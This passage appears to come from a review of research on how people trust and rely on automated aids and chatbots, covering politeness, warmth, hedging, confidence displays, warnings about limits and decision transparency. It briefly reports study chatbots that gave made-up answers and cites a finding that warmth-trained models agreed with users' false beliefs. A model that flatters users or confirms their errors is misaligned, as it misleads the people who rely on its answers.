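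The two experiments also conflict less than their main results suggest. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin class the engine aid as one that helps people interpret information, which puts it at the same stage of automation as Clemson's unsorted list. Etiquette had no significant effect on accuracy with the unsorted list or in the battlefield task, where the stakes seem closer to those of an engine fault. These are the conditions most like the earlier experiment. Rudeness helped the Clemson students only in the taxi task and with the sorted list.

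The simplest reading is that "etiquette" covers both interruptions and wording, which affect people differently. Interruptions make people's work harder, while blunt wording may make them concentrate, or doubt themselves and rely on the machine. If so, an engine aid that did not interrupt but gave rude messages might have done little damage.

The setting probably matters too. Guyton cites an experiment with automated tutors in which good etiquette improved students' motivation, confidence, satisfaction and performance. Confidence is useful to someone who is learning to do a task alone, but it can make people less willing to follow a machine when they would do better to follow it.

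### A polite chatbot that makes things up

Chatbots are rarely rude, so it is more useful to compare polite ones with neutral ones. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 120 students a simulated chatbot to help with 30 difficult quiz questions, while another 76 worked alone. The chatbot answered 21 questions correctly and gave plausible but made-up answers to the other nine. For example, it credited Hearst Castle in California to an imaginary Italian immigrant. The answers were neutral for 68 students and included polite phrases such as "with respect" for the other 52. All of them learned after each question whether they had answered correctly.

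Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report no significant difference in students' average trust between the neutral chatbot (6.03) and the polite one (5.69). But students chose the false answer the chatbot had made up less often with the polite version (20%) than with the neutral one (25%). With the polite version, they were also slightly better at telling true answers from false ones, scoring .80 compared with .79 on an index where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and were more cautious about the chatbot's answers in general.

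The effect may be larger than those figures suggest, because they fit better as shares of all 30 questions. If 20% were the share of the nine false answers that students accepted, the polite group's other results would limit its quiz score to about 68%, but it scored 69%. As shares of all 30 questions, the figures mean that students accepted about 91% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, against 89% and 67% for the polite chatbot. Students believed both chatbots far too readily, but the polite one less so. On this reading, d' would be about 0.4 for the neutral chatbot and 0.8 for the polite one, and c would be about −1.2 and −0.8.

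Polite wording such as "with respect" surprisingly helped students spot falsehoods. Students found the quiz more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot (4.71 compared with 3.75), and Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin suggest that the wording drew more attention to the answers. They also mention that the politeness may have been a novelty.

A third possibility is that making the answers polite also changed their content. The researchers had an AI system rewrite the neutral answers. In the published example, the polite version of the false story about Hearst Castle ends by saying that the architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry". The polite version of the true answer contains no such hint of doubt. If other false answers contained similar phrases, students could have used them to recognize false answers, and the result would be weak evidence about the effect of politeness.

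### Longer answers and confident phrases

Length is a simpler feature of an answer than politeness. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers to either multiple-choice academic questions or trivia questions. The study used three models, which answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly.

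Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives .50. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about .59 to .60. The models' internal probabilities scored .75 to .78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

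For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest answers, of about nine words, gave no explanation. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers without any, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring .54 with long explanations and .57 with none. The data were about four times as likely if length did not affect this ability as if it did.

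The extra words included reasons, which an expert could have checked, perhaps finding the errors. Most participants weren't experts, and for them a longer explanation only increased acceptance, or at least produced the equivalent change in their ratings.

The answers also varied in expressed certainty, with some beginning "I am sure" and others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". On average, people had less confidence in the "somewhat sure" answers than in the "sure" ones, and least in the "not sure" ones, for all three models and both kinds of question. Lee and See, however, mention earlier research in which assertive and tentative wording appealed to different kinds of users.

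### Hedging that tracks errors

In that part of the experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed each question about equally often with each phrase, so "I am not sure" was no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Hedging can make people more cautious either way, but it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is more frequent on wrong answers.

Which answers a chatbot hedges matters a lot. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and sounds sure of 50 and unsure of the other 50. Users have no other way to judge the answers, so they accept 80% of those that sound sure and 40% of the rest.

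| | Hedges at random | Hedges mostly on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that sound sure | 30 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Wrong answers that sound sure | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| All answers accepted | 60% | 60% |
| d' | 0 | 0.65 |

Users accept 60 answers from either chatbot, so a measure of overall reliance would show no difference. If the chatbot hedged on every answer, users would accept 40% of both right and wrong answers, losing 36 right answers to avoid 24 wrong ones.

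Steyvers and colleagues then tested informative hedging by reusing the same data. They kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model was unsure. In these ratings, people estimated more accurately how often the models were right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with all three models. This was a simulation, and nobody used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout. People who did might come to take its hedges more seriously or stop noticing them. A number such as "60% sure" could convey the same information more precisely.

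The people with multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves. Informative hedging improved their judgement but didn't make these choices more accurate. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know what to replace it with. Informative hedges are more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

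### Warmth and flattery

Some people are misled by a chatbot even when they are free to check its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, with a chatbot on the same page and a button for searching the web. The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. When asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, for example, it gave either the correct answer, a tigress from Champawat, or a wrong one, the malaria mosquito. Participants could consult any source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

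Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. The warm answers were rewritten versions of the neutral ones, with the same facts and errors. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm.

That is worse than an acceptance shift if warmth did not raise agreement with right answers by as much. The difference in warmth was also fairly small, because people rated even the neutral chatbot as quite warm (4.78, compared with 5.66 for the warm one). Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influences people without their noticing. They asked only about trust in chatbots in general, and only after the task, so the result concerns reliance, and warmth may or may not have changed what people thought of this chatbot.

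Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person. Some checked everything and others nothing, and those who already trusted chatbots behaved differently from those who didn't. Warmth therefore seems to have affected what people concluded more than whether they checked. Consulting a second AI system predicted better answers, but visiting more ordinary websites did not, perhaps because the researchers had used the misleading answers that came up most often in web searches as the chatbot's errors.

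This result may differ from the finding that students were harder to fool with a polite chatbot because "with respect" is formal and distant, while emojis and enthusiasm suggest a friend. The students also learned after every question whether they had been right, which regularly reminded them that the chatbot made things up.

The warm chatbot opens with flattery ("Amazing question!"), but neither this experiment nor the Clemson one tested flattery by itself. Together they suggest that the effect of flattery may depend on what people are praised for. The polite Clemson aid praised students for correct answers, and those students were more confident about working alone. The chatbot praised people for asking a question, which gave them no reason to think they knew the answer.

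People's ratings suggest that warmth affects trust much less than competence does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), the difference in trust between the least and most competent versions of a language model was almost four times the difference between the coldest and warmest (2.31 points compared with 0.60). Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels. People also trusted a model more when it showed that it understood how the user felt, but not when it appeared to share the feeling. Warmth and competence did not interact, so warmth seems to have raised trust in a less competent model about as much as in a more competent one.

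A small effect on ratings can still be harmful if a warm system also makes more mistakes. In experiments like Yazan and colleagues', the researchers make the warm and neutral chatbots wrong equally often, but training a model to be warm may also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised the error rates of five models by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes could do harm. The warmer models gave worse medical advice and promoted conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

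Agreement of this kind is a more serious form of flattery than a compliment, because it changes the answer. Users also tend not to check it. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people failed to check results that confirmed their existing beliefs, and a user who hears their mistake repeated back may take it for independent support.

Warmth's effects on a chatbot's error rate and on users' acceptance of those errors would multiply. Suppose a neutral chatbot gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and its users accept half of them, and so form 10 false beliefs. If warmth raises the errors to 35 and the acceptance rate to 60%, they form 21. Standard tests may not detect this, since the warmer models did as well on common benchmarks as the originals.

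## Telling users how reliable a system is and where it fails

A phrase such as "I am not sure" gives users only a rough idea of how likely a system is to be wrong. Designers can tell users more directly how often the system is right, its confidence in a particular answer, or when it tends to fail. Hoff and Bashir count such information as part of transparency and feedback.

People also learn about a system by using it, but they learn slowly, and only if they find out when it was wrong. Designers can add four kinds of information:

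- An overall reliability figure saves users a long period of observation. Someone who has seen an aid get 16 of 20 answers right can't rule out a long-run rate of 60% or 90%, whereas its makers may have tested it on thousands of cases.
- Confidence for each case lets users treat the next answer differently from the last one, before they know how either turned out.
- Advance warning of limits prepares users for failures they haven't seen yet. A driver who waits to observe a rare failure may observe it in a crash.
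- Feedback on past results tells users whether an answer was right when they couldn't have found out for themselves. Someone who checks a mole with a phone app may never learn whether it was really harmless.

### One figure for the whole system

*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) summarises earlier research in which people trusted and used automation more when they heard that its overall accuracy was over 70%, and tended to distrust it when the figure was under 60%. But Ventura and colleagues cite experiments in which the accuracy people saw often influenced them more than the accuracy the experimenters stated. An overall figure may therefore matter most before someone has used the system much.

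Users can't tell which outputs to reject from an overall reliability figure, even an accurate one. Suppose an aid answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its user has a 60% chance of answering any one of them correctly alone. A user who knows the 70% figure should accept every answer, because the aid is more likely to be right each time. The figure is useful for that decision, since the same user should ignore an aid that was right only half the time. But if the user tries to allow for the 30 errors by rejecting 30 answers at random, they will on average discard 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones. They will get about 18 of those 30 questions right themselves, for a total of 67 correct decisions instead of 70.

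Now suppose the aid also shows its confidence in each answer, with 90% for 60 of the answers and 40% for the other 40. These figures are accurate, so 54 of the first 60 answers are right and 16 of the other 40. The user accepts the first 60 and works out the rest alone, getting 24 of them right, for a total of 78 correct decisions. The aid is no more accurate than before, but the user now accepts 77% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 1.6.

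The user in this example rejects the 40% answers because they could do better themselves. If their own success rate had been 30%, they would have been right to accept those answers. According to research that Ventura and colleagues mention, an AI system's confidence is not enough by itself, because users also have to consider their own chance of being right.

An overall reliability figure also doesn't show what kind of errors a system makes. A car that brakes for no reason on a quarter of its trips and one that fails to detect a pedestrian on a quarter of its trips are both 75% reliable.

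### Chance of success or chance of failure

People often react more strongly to a possible loss than to an equal gain, so they may trust a system less when told it is "wrong 20% of the time" than when told it is "right 80% of the time", though the two mean the same. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such wording affects trust in an automated car. Thirty people each took 16 simulated trips through fog to a junction, where the car suggested braking or going straight on and they had seven seconds to decide. The suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group.

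Before each trip, a screen described the car's reliability in words, without figures. In the 75% group, for example, it said the car had either a "relatively high" chance of success or a "relatively low" chance of failure. Average trust was 3.47 out of 5 after the positive wording and 3.56 after the negative, but the difference was not significant (p = .092). The car's actual reliability had a much larger effect, with average trust of 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 in the three groups.

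This is weak evidence that framing doesn't matter, because the drivers hardly needed the description. They followed the suggestion on 100%, 76% and 52% of trips, almost exactly as often as it was right, and 98% of all trips ended successfully. Evidently they could see whether anyone was at the junction. Several said they noticed no difference between the two wordings, and one had grown numb to them by the last few trips. Framing would be more likely to matter if users couldn't check the suggestion, or if they read the description once, when deciding whether to use the car.

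Every driver also received a description that matched the car's reliability, so the experiment compares two ways of disclosing reliability. It doesn't show whether disclosing reliability is better than telling drivers nothing about it.

### Pilots and icing

Confidence figures that changed from case to case improved pilots' decisions in a flight simulator. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. Ice sometimes built up on the aircraft, and a neural-network aid helped the pilots detect it and respond. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price gives as 70%. The others saw the aid's current confidence and its confidence on the previous four occasions.

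The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls, in which a wing loses lift, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. According to Price, pilots who had only the overall figure made about twice as many errors and were more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially when they were busy.

The pilots seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more cautious. If the display had made them wary of all the aid's advice, they would have rejected good advice too, and probably handled the ice worse.

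The pilots with the changing display also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the other group had only its accuracy to go on. Perhaps people keep paying attention to a figure that changes, whereas one they hear only once fades as they form their own impression.

The display combined current confidence with a recent trend, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. The display may also have drawn attention away from other instruments. McGuirl and Sarter tested this by having pilots watch a panel for equipment failures, but every pilot in both groups missed every failure, so the test couldn't detect a difference.

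### Choosing a drug plan

Price tried to extend this result from pilots to consumers. On a simulated website, 100 people aged 18 to 27 had 45 seconds to pick the best prescription drug plan from a table of 15, using criteria such as the monthly premium. An aid suggested a plan, and people could agree, disagree or look at some alternatives first. After each choice they learned whether it was right.

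The aid's confidence was 25%, 50% or 75%. One group saw it as a number, one as a pie chart with a number, one as a number on a labelled scale, and one as a cartoon face that ranged from sad to happy. A fifth group saw no confidence display. Price had expected the face to work best, because people read expressions without effort. Everyone used two versions of the aid. In one, its confidence matched its accuracy, so that, for example, it was right on 25% of the questions where its confidence was 25%. In the other, it was right 67% of the time at every confidence level.

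The table shows how much people depended on the aid, on the diabetes study's scale from 1 (disagreeing immediately) to 4 (agreeing immediately). For the fifth group, the columns refer to the software's confidence, which was not displayed on the screen.

| | 25% confidence | 50% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence, shown | 2.10 | 2.62 | 3.15 |
| Accurate confidence, hidden | 2.19 | 2.49 | 2.94 |
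| Meaningless confidence, shown | 2.65 | 3.38 | 3.13 |
| Meaningless confidence, hidden | 2.78 | 3.54 | 2.99 |

In the first row, people who saw the aid's confidence depended on it more when it had good reason to be confident, but people who saw no confidence display did much the same. They could compare the suggested plan with the criteria and see when it didn't fit. The face did no better than the number, and neither did significantly better than no display on any measure.

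The displays may still have helped a little. Dependence rose by 1.05 points between the lowest and highest accurate confidence when people could see it, and by 0.75 when they couldn't. With only 20 people in the group without a display, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit that small. Trust ratings rose significantly with accurate confidence only when people could see it, from 3.71 to 4.68 out of 7. As with several designs in earlier sections, the display seems to have affected ratings more clearly than behaviour.

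Price suggests that the results differ from those of the icing experiment because the type of task was different. A confidence figure is most useful to someone who can't easily check the answer. A pilot on approach can't go outside to look for ice, whereas someone choosing a drug plan has all the facts on the screen and needs only time to read them.

### When the confidence display is wrong

A user who trusts a confidence display depends on the accuracy of both the aid's answers and its confidence estimates. The earlier example of 100 questions shows how the estimates can fail. The aid gets 70 right, and the user accepts an answer if the confidence displayed for it is above 60%, the user's own success rate.

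| What the aid shows | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure of 70% | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70 |
| Accurate figures of 90% and 40% | 54 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 78 |
| The same figures, attached to answers at random | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 66 |
| Inflated figures, 99% for 90% and 80% for 40% | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70 |

Random figures are worse than no figures, because the user rejects good answers for no reason. Inflated figures raise the number of accepted answers from 60 to 100. But they still rank the answers correctly, so a user who finds out that "80%" answers are usually wrong can start rejecting them and get back to 78. Users can't correct for random figures in this way.

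Price's aid displayed confidence figures that were unrelated to its reliability. People who saw the figures answered 74% of questions correctly when the aid showed 25% confidence, compared with 79% and 80% at the other two confidence levels, although the aid was equally reliable at all three. Price concludes that a wrongly low figure led people to distrust good advice.

The table of dependence scores doesn't support that conclusion. Dependence was lower on questions marked 25% than on those marked 50%, by 0.73 points among people who could see these percentages and by 0.76 among people who couldn't. Since the drop was about the same in both groups, the questions marked 25% probably differed in some other way, such as being harder. The experiment also doesn't show that wrong confidence is harmless, because people doing this task paid little attention to confidence of any kind.

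A related icing experiment by Sarter and colleagues gives better evidence of harm, although the aid gave wrong information about the ice rather than wrong confidence figures. Accurate information helped people handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than in the baseline condition. The harm was greatest in unfamiliar icing conditions, where people presumably had the least knowledge to check the aid against. It was also greater with displays that gave commands than with displays that only reported the state of the aircraft. A confidence figure is closer to a status report because it leaves the decision to the user, but that may do little to protect someone who has no other way to judge.

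Confidence scores can mislead users because a model can give a high score to an input unlike anything in its training data. The skin cancer system that Ventura and colleagues used therefore showed two scores. The first was the model's estimate of how likely melanoma was. The second, a reliability score, measured how closely the model's processing of the image matched its processing of similar training images, to show whether the image was like those it had been trained on. For one lesion, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11, so a user who saw only the first score would have taken the answer as nearly certain.

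### Seeing the aid make mistakes

Users can't discover that a confidence display is wrong unless they know whether the system's past answers were right. Without that feedback, they may learn little from experience. Ventura and colleagues expected people's trust to match the skin cancer system's performance better as they worked through 15 cases, but found no evidence that it did. The participants were never told which lesions were cancerous, so they seem to have had no way to judge how well the system performed.

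One problem with feedback is that people can overreact to errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

An overall figure could help here by making the mistakes less surprising. So could a running score, which would put each mistake beside the successes that people tend to forget. (Feedback on how well users' own trust has matched the system is another option, but it trains the user more than it describes the machine.)

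Dzindolet and colleagues told some students why the aid might make mistakes. These students trusted and relied on the aid more. When the aid was reliable, this corrected an overreaction to its mistakes, but the explanation also raised trust when the aid didn't deserve it.

That result is worrying because it suggests that openness about errors does not necessarily make people careful. The students seem to have treated the explanation as an excuse for the errors. An error with a known cause may seem less like a sign of general incompetence, and a system whose makers understand its faults may seem well managed, but neither impression is evidence of how often the errors occur.

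Telling users why an aid makes errors can help them judge when to trust it, if they can recognise the cases where the reason applies. For example, users who know that an aid mistakes shadows for people can doubt its alarms in shadowy pictures and trust them more elsewhere. Showing users how an aid reaches its answers can also affect trust, as Oduor (2006) found in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* with an aid for running a simulated city, but this is different from telling them where the aid has failed.

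### Warning drivers about malfunctions

If an explanation can repair trust after an error, a warning beforehand might prevent the loss of trust. Two driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University, published in 2019, tested this with a car that could drive and overtake by itself on a motorway. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre.

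In the first experiment, with 31 people, the car malfunctioned halfway through the trip for one of the two groups. It sounded an alert, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Average trust in that group fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after one more successful manoeuvre.

The second experiment, with 47 people, added the warning. Half of them learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. Again, the car malfunctioned for about half of each group.

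| Trust of drivers whose car malfunctioned | Before | Just after | After the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed warning (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Little warning (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |

The temporary dip in trust was significant among drivers who got little warning but not among those who got a detailed one. The researchers conclude that the detailed warning prevented the dip. But they tested each group separately, and a significant result in one small group and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the groups differ. The first experiment offers some support for the idea that the explanation, rather than the practice, prevents the dip. Everyone in it had also practised with a malfunction, but without learning the cause, and trust still dipped.

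Steadier trust is not necessarily better trust. A calibrated driver who heard about the glare problem should have trusted the car a little less from the start, and then had no reason to change their mind when the problem occurred. The warned drivers' trust held steady when the problem occurred, but it was not clearly lower beforehand. After the practice drives, trust averaged 5.19 among people who had received the detailed warning and 5.33 among the rest, which was not a significant difference. The warning may therefore have kept trust from falling after the problem without first lowering it to account for the problem, much as the explanation did for the students with the unreliable aid. On the other hand, one harmless stop in a trip is weak evidence against a car, so a large fall in trust would have been an overreaction. The experiments did not measure whether warned drivers watched the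 road more closely when a white truck came into view, which would have shown that they understood the warning.

Warnings during a drive can lower trust even when they are correct. In the first experiment, the car twice asked the driver to take over because it was about to reach a situation it couldn't handle. Across both groups, trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after the first request and then recovered. Trust fell again after the second request and had not recovered by the final rating.

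### Showing people a medical AI system's limits

Ventura and colleagues tested advance warnings on a much larger scale in the experiment with 418 people and 15 skin lesions. Before the task, a low-information group saw no examples of the AI system's predictions. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A limits group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal.

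Participants then rated their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100. Trust averaged 67 in the low-information group and 73 in the limits group, a significant difference. Participants who learned about a serious weakness thus trusted the predictions slightly more, as the students and the soldiers had. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been to begin with.

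Ventura and colleagues take the result as a sign that disclosing limits can matter. But the limits group also saw examples, which the low-information group did not. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw one confident and one unconfident example but was not warned about rotation or blurring. That group averaged about 71, not significantly different from the limits group's 73. Most of the six-point gap may therefore have come from the examples, and the warning may have had almost no effect.

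The content of the warning could explain why. Participants saw one fixed image of each lesion and couldn't check whether turning the camera slightly would have changed the prediction. They knew the system was fragile but not which predictions were affected, so the warning gave them no reason to trust one prediction less than another. A warning that the system does badly on blurred photographs would have been easier to use, because people can see when a photograph is blurred.

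## Explaining what a system is doing and why

In the skin cancer experiment, giving the reasons behind each prediction might have helped people decide which predictions to doubt. A general warning could not do this. If an explanation shows that the system overlooked something, a user can reject that one answer and still accept the next. Human factors researchers regularly recommend such explanations to help people work with automation.

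### Three levels of transparency

Many of these displays follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes the model as a series of levels, each adding to the one before.

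Suppose a decision aid has to recommend either a drone or an unmanned boat to search a stretch of coast, and the commander cares mostly about speed. The boat would take 24 minutes to get there. The drone would take 20 minutes in still air, but a headwind on its route adds 8.

- **Level 1 (current state and aims):** the aid shows that it recommends the boat and is giving most weight to a fast arrival.
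- **Level 2 (reasoning):** it also shows that it added 8 minutes to the drone's time because of the wind.
- **Level 3 (projected outcome and uncertainty):** it also shows that it expects the boat to arrive after 24 minutes and the drone after 28, and how sure it is of those times.

Suppose the aid overlooks the wind and recommends the drone. A Level 1 display doesn't reveal the mistake, because the aim is still correct. A Level 2 display shows the factors the aid considered, and a user who looks at the map can notice that the wind is missing. A Level 3 display also gives a precise-looking but wrong prediction that the drone will arrive after 20 minutes. The user can catch the error only by comparing the explanation with other information, such as the map.

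### How reasons could change reliance

A user who makes that comparison is checking the aid's reasons. Such users should reject more wrong advice because they find the mistakes behind it, and they may accept more right advice because they can confirm that it makes sense. Both changes improve their discrimination (d'). This works only if the explanation reflects how the aid actually reached its answer, and if the user has some independent information and makes the effort to use it.

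Other users may barely read the reasons and take their presence as a sign of competence, much as people may infer from a well-made screen that the software behind it works. Since the aid gives reasons for its wrong answers too, these users will probably show an acceptance shift, meaning that they accept more of its advice whether it is right or wrong.

If an explanation helps people check a system's advice, they should accept wrong advice less often, but if it makes the system seem competent, they should accept wrong advice more often. Trust and acceptance of right advice could rise in either case, so to distinguish the two, an experiment has to report separately how often people reject wrong advice.

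### The Australian experiments

Researchers at the University of Western Australia reported this figure in a series of experiments with a task much like the one involving the drone and the boat. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had 131 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Their importance varied between missions, and environmental conditions such as rain could change the vehicles' scores. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and students had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. They then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

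The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a relevant factor, miscalculated a factor's effect, or both.

Each student did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the aid gave each of the three capabilities, which is roughly Level 1. The high-transparency display covered roughly all three levels. It marked which vehicle the aid rated better on each capability. It also had a graph of the factors the aid had included, the amount added or subtracted for each, and the resulting scores. If the aid had overlooked a factor, it was missing from the graph, and if the aid had miscalculated one, the graph showed the wrong number. On a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, the graph contained a harmless error, so students couldn't just reject every plan with a mistake in it.

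Half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this information made no overall difference to any outcome. The table shows the results for the 64 students who did not see it.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| d' | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.9 | 10.7 |
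| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

High transparency helped students tell right advice from wrong, but only because they accepted right advice more often. They rejected wrong advice about as often as before, even though the screen now showed the evidence against it.

The values of d' and c suggest that with high transparency, students became better at telling right advice from wrong but also more willing to accept both. By a rough calculation from the average rates, students would have accepted about 89% of the right advice and 23% of the wrong advice if only their ability to tell the two apart had changed. They actually accepted 91% and 27%. On this reading, students did some checking, but their greater willingness to agree cancelled most of its benefit for wrong advice.

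The same pattern could arise without any change in how competent the aid seemed, because the graph did some of the students' arithmetic for them. Comparing the bars gave students the same answer as the aid. This was quick and prevented slips when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, students also had to look at the map to avoid its error. Some students may have caught errors they would otherwise have missed, while others copied errors they would otherwise have avoided. The shorter decision times and slightly lower workload fit this account well.

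In practice missions without the aid, the students chose the right vehicle 84% of the time. With the aid, they were right on about 82% of missions with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency. A student who ignored the aid and stayed 84% accurate would have rejected 84% of its wrong advice, whereas students given the full explanation rejected only 73%. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and they came first, but it suggests that the advice itself led students into some errors and that the explanations did little to help them avoid those errors.

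### When people check the reasons

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft did not find that the fuller display was especially useful to students who saw confidence labels. They had expected the "somewhat confident" label to prompt these students to check the reasons. Even with high transparency, students rejected only 67% of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident", compared with 75% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident".

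A reliable aid may discourage checking in a similar way. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier experiment from the same research group, tested aids that were right either 65% or 90% of the time. With high transparency, people accepted right advice about equally often from both aids, but they rejected less of the wrong advice from the more reliable one. The evidence for this difference is modest, because the overall interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant for wrong advice. If the difference is real, it makes some sense, since checking takes effort and seldom finds an error when the aid is nearly always right. It would also mean that explanations protect people less from the mistakes of more reliable systems.

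Checking also depends on time and concentration. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people decided after either 25 or 12 seconds. They used the advice less accurately under time pressure, and high transparency helped overall but did not offset this loss. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that more transparency improved accuracy only among people who were better at controlling their attention. These results fit the idea that explanations help people check the advice, because an explanation that works just by looking impressive shouldn't require much concentration.

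If people don't study reasons that appear automatically, they might study reasons they have asked for. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this idea with an aid that was right 80% of the time. The researchers set the level of transparency on some missions and let students choose it on others.

Students chose high transparency on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although its only downside was the effort of reading. In the first experiment, they tended to choose it for missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than a fixed low- or high-transparency display in either experiment.

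More surprisingly, fixed high transparency did not significantly improve discrimination either. In the first experiment, with 73 students, acceptance of right advice rose from 88% to 92%, and response bias (c) moved from −0.30 to −0.48. Neither sensitivity (d') nor the rejection of wrong advice changed significantly. This looks like a shift toward accepting advice, as the competence route predicts.

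Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that their procedure had made the reasons harder to use. The two fixed displays had alternated unpredictably, and students had previewed each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared. In the second experiment, with 88 students, they dropped the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. The overall difference in d' was still not significant (p = .07). But among students who used a fixed display in their last block, those with high transparency discriminated better than those with low transparency, a difference that was absent in the first block. People may need practice before they can use an explanation well, though comparisons within blocks involve smaller groups.

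The researchers pooled these two experiments with four of their earlier ones. Across all six, high transparency increased acceptance of right advice, discrimination, trust and the tendency to agree with the aid. It also sped up correct decisions and made the work feel lighter. It did not increase rejection of wrong advice. Six experiments are a solid basis for that conclusion about this task, but they all come from one group and mostly tested students, who had no other work to do at the same time.

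*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested another way to encourage checking. It combined high or low transparency with feedback on how well calibrated participants' trust was. If their trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. High transparency again improved how accurately participants used the advice. The feedback did not, nor did it make transparency more useful.

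This may be because a message about a person's trust, like an overall reliability figure, contains no clue about which advice is wrong.

### Does transparency make trust track reliability?

An explanation could also help people judge the aid as a whole, by showing them that a poor aid keeps making mistakes. Testing this requires experiments that vary transparency and reliability together. In a master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) found few such experiments.

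Experiments on whether transparency changes the effect of reliability on trust have produced conflicting results. Short reports that two experiments found no interaction between transparency and reliability. In the Australian experiment with the 65% and 90% reliable aids, transparency reduced the effect of reliability on trust, which Lee and See would call worse resolution. In a 2017 experiment on running a coffee factory, transparency increased that effect and so improved resolution. The displays in these two experiments had little in common, since participants in the coffee experiment saw either one line or several lines of text about what the system was doing.

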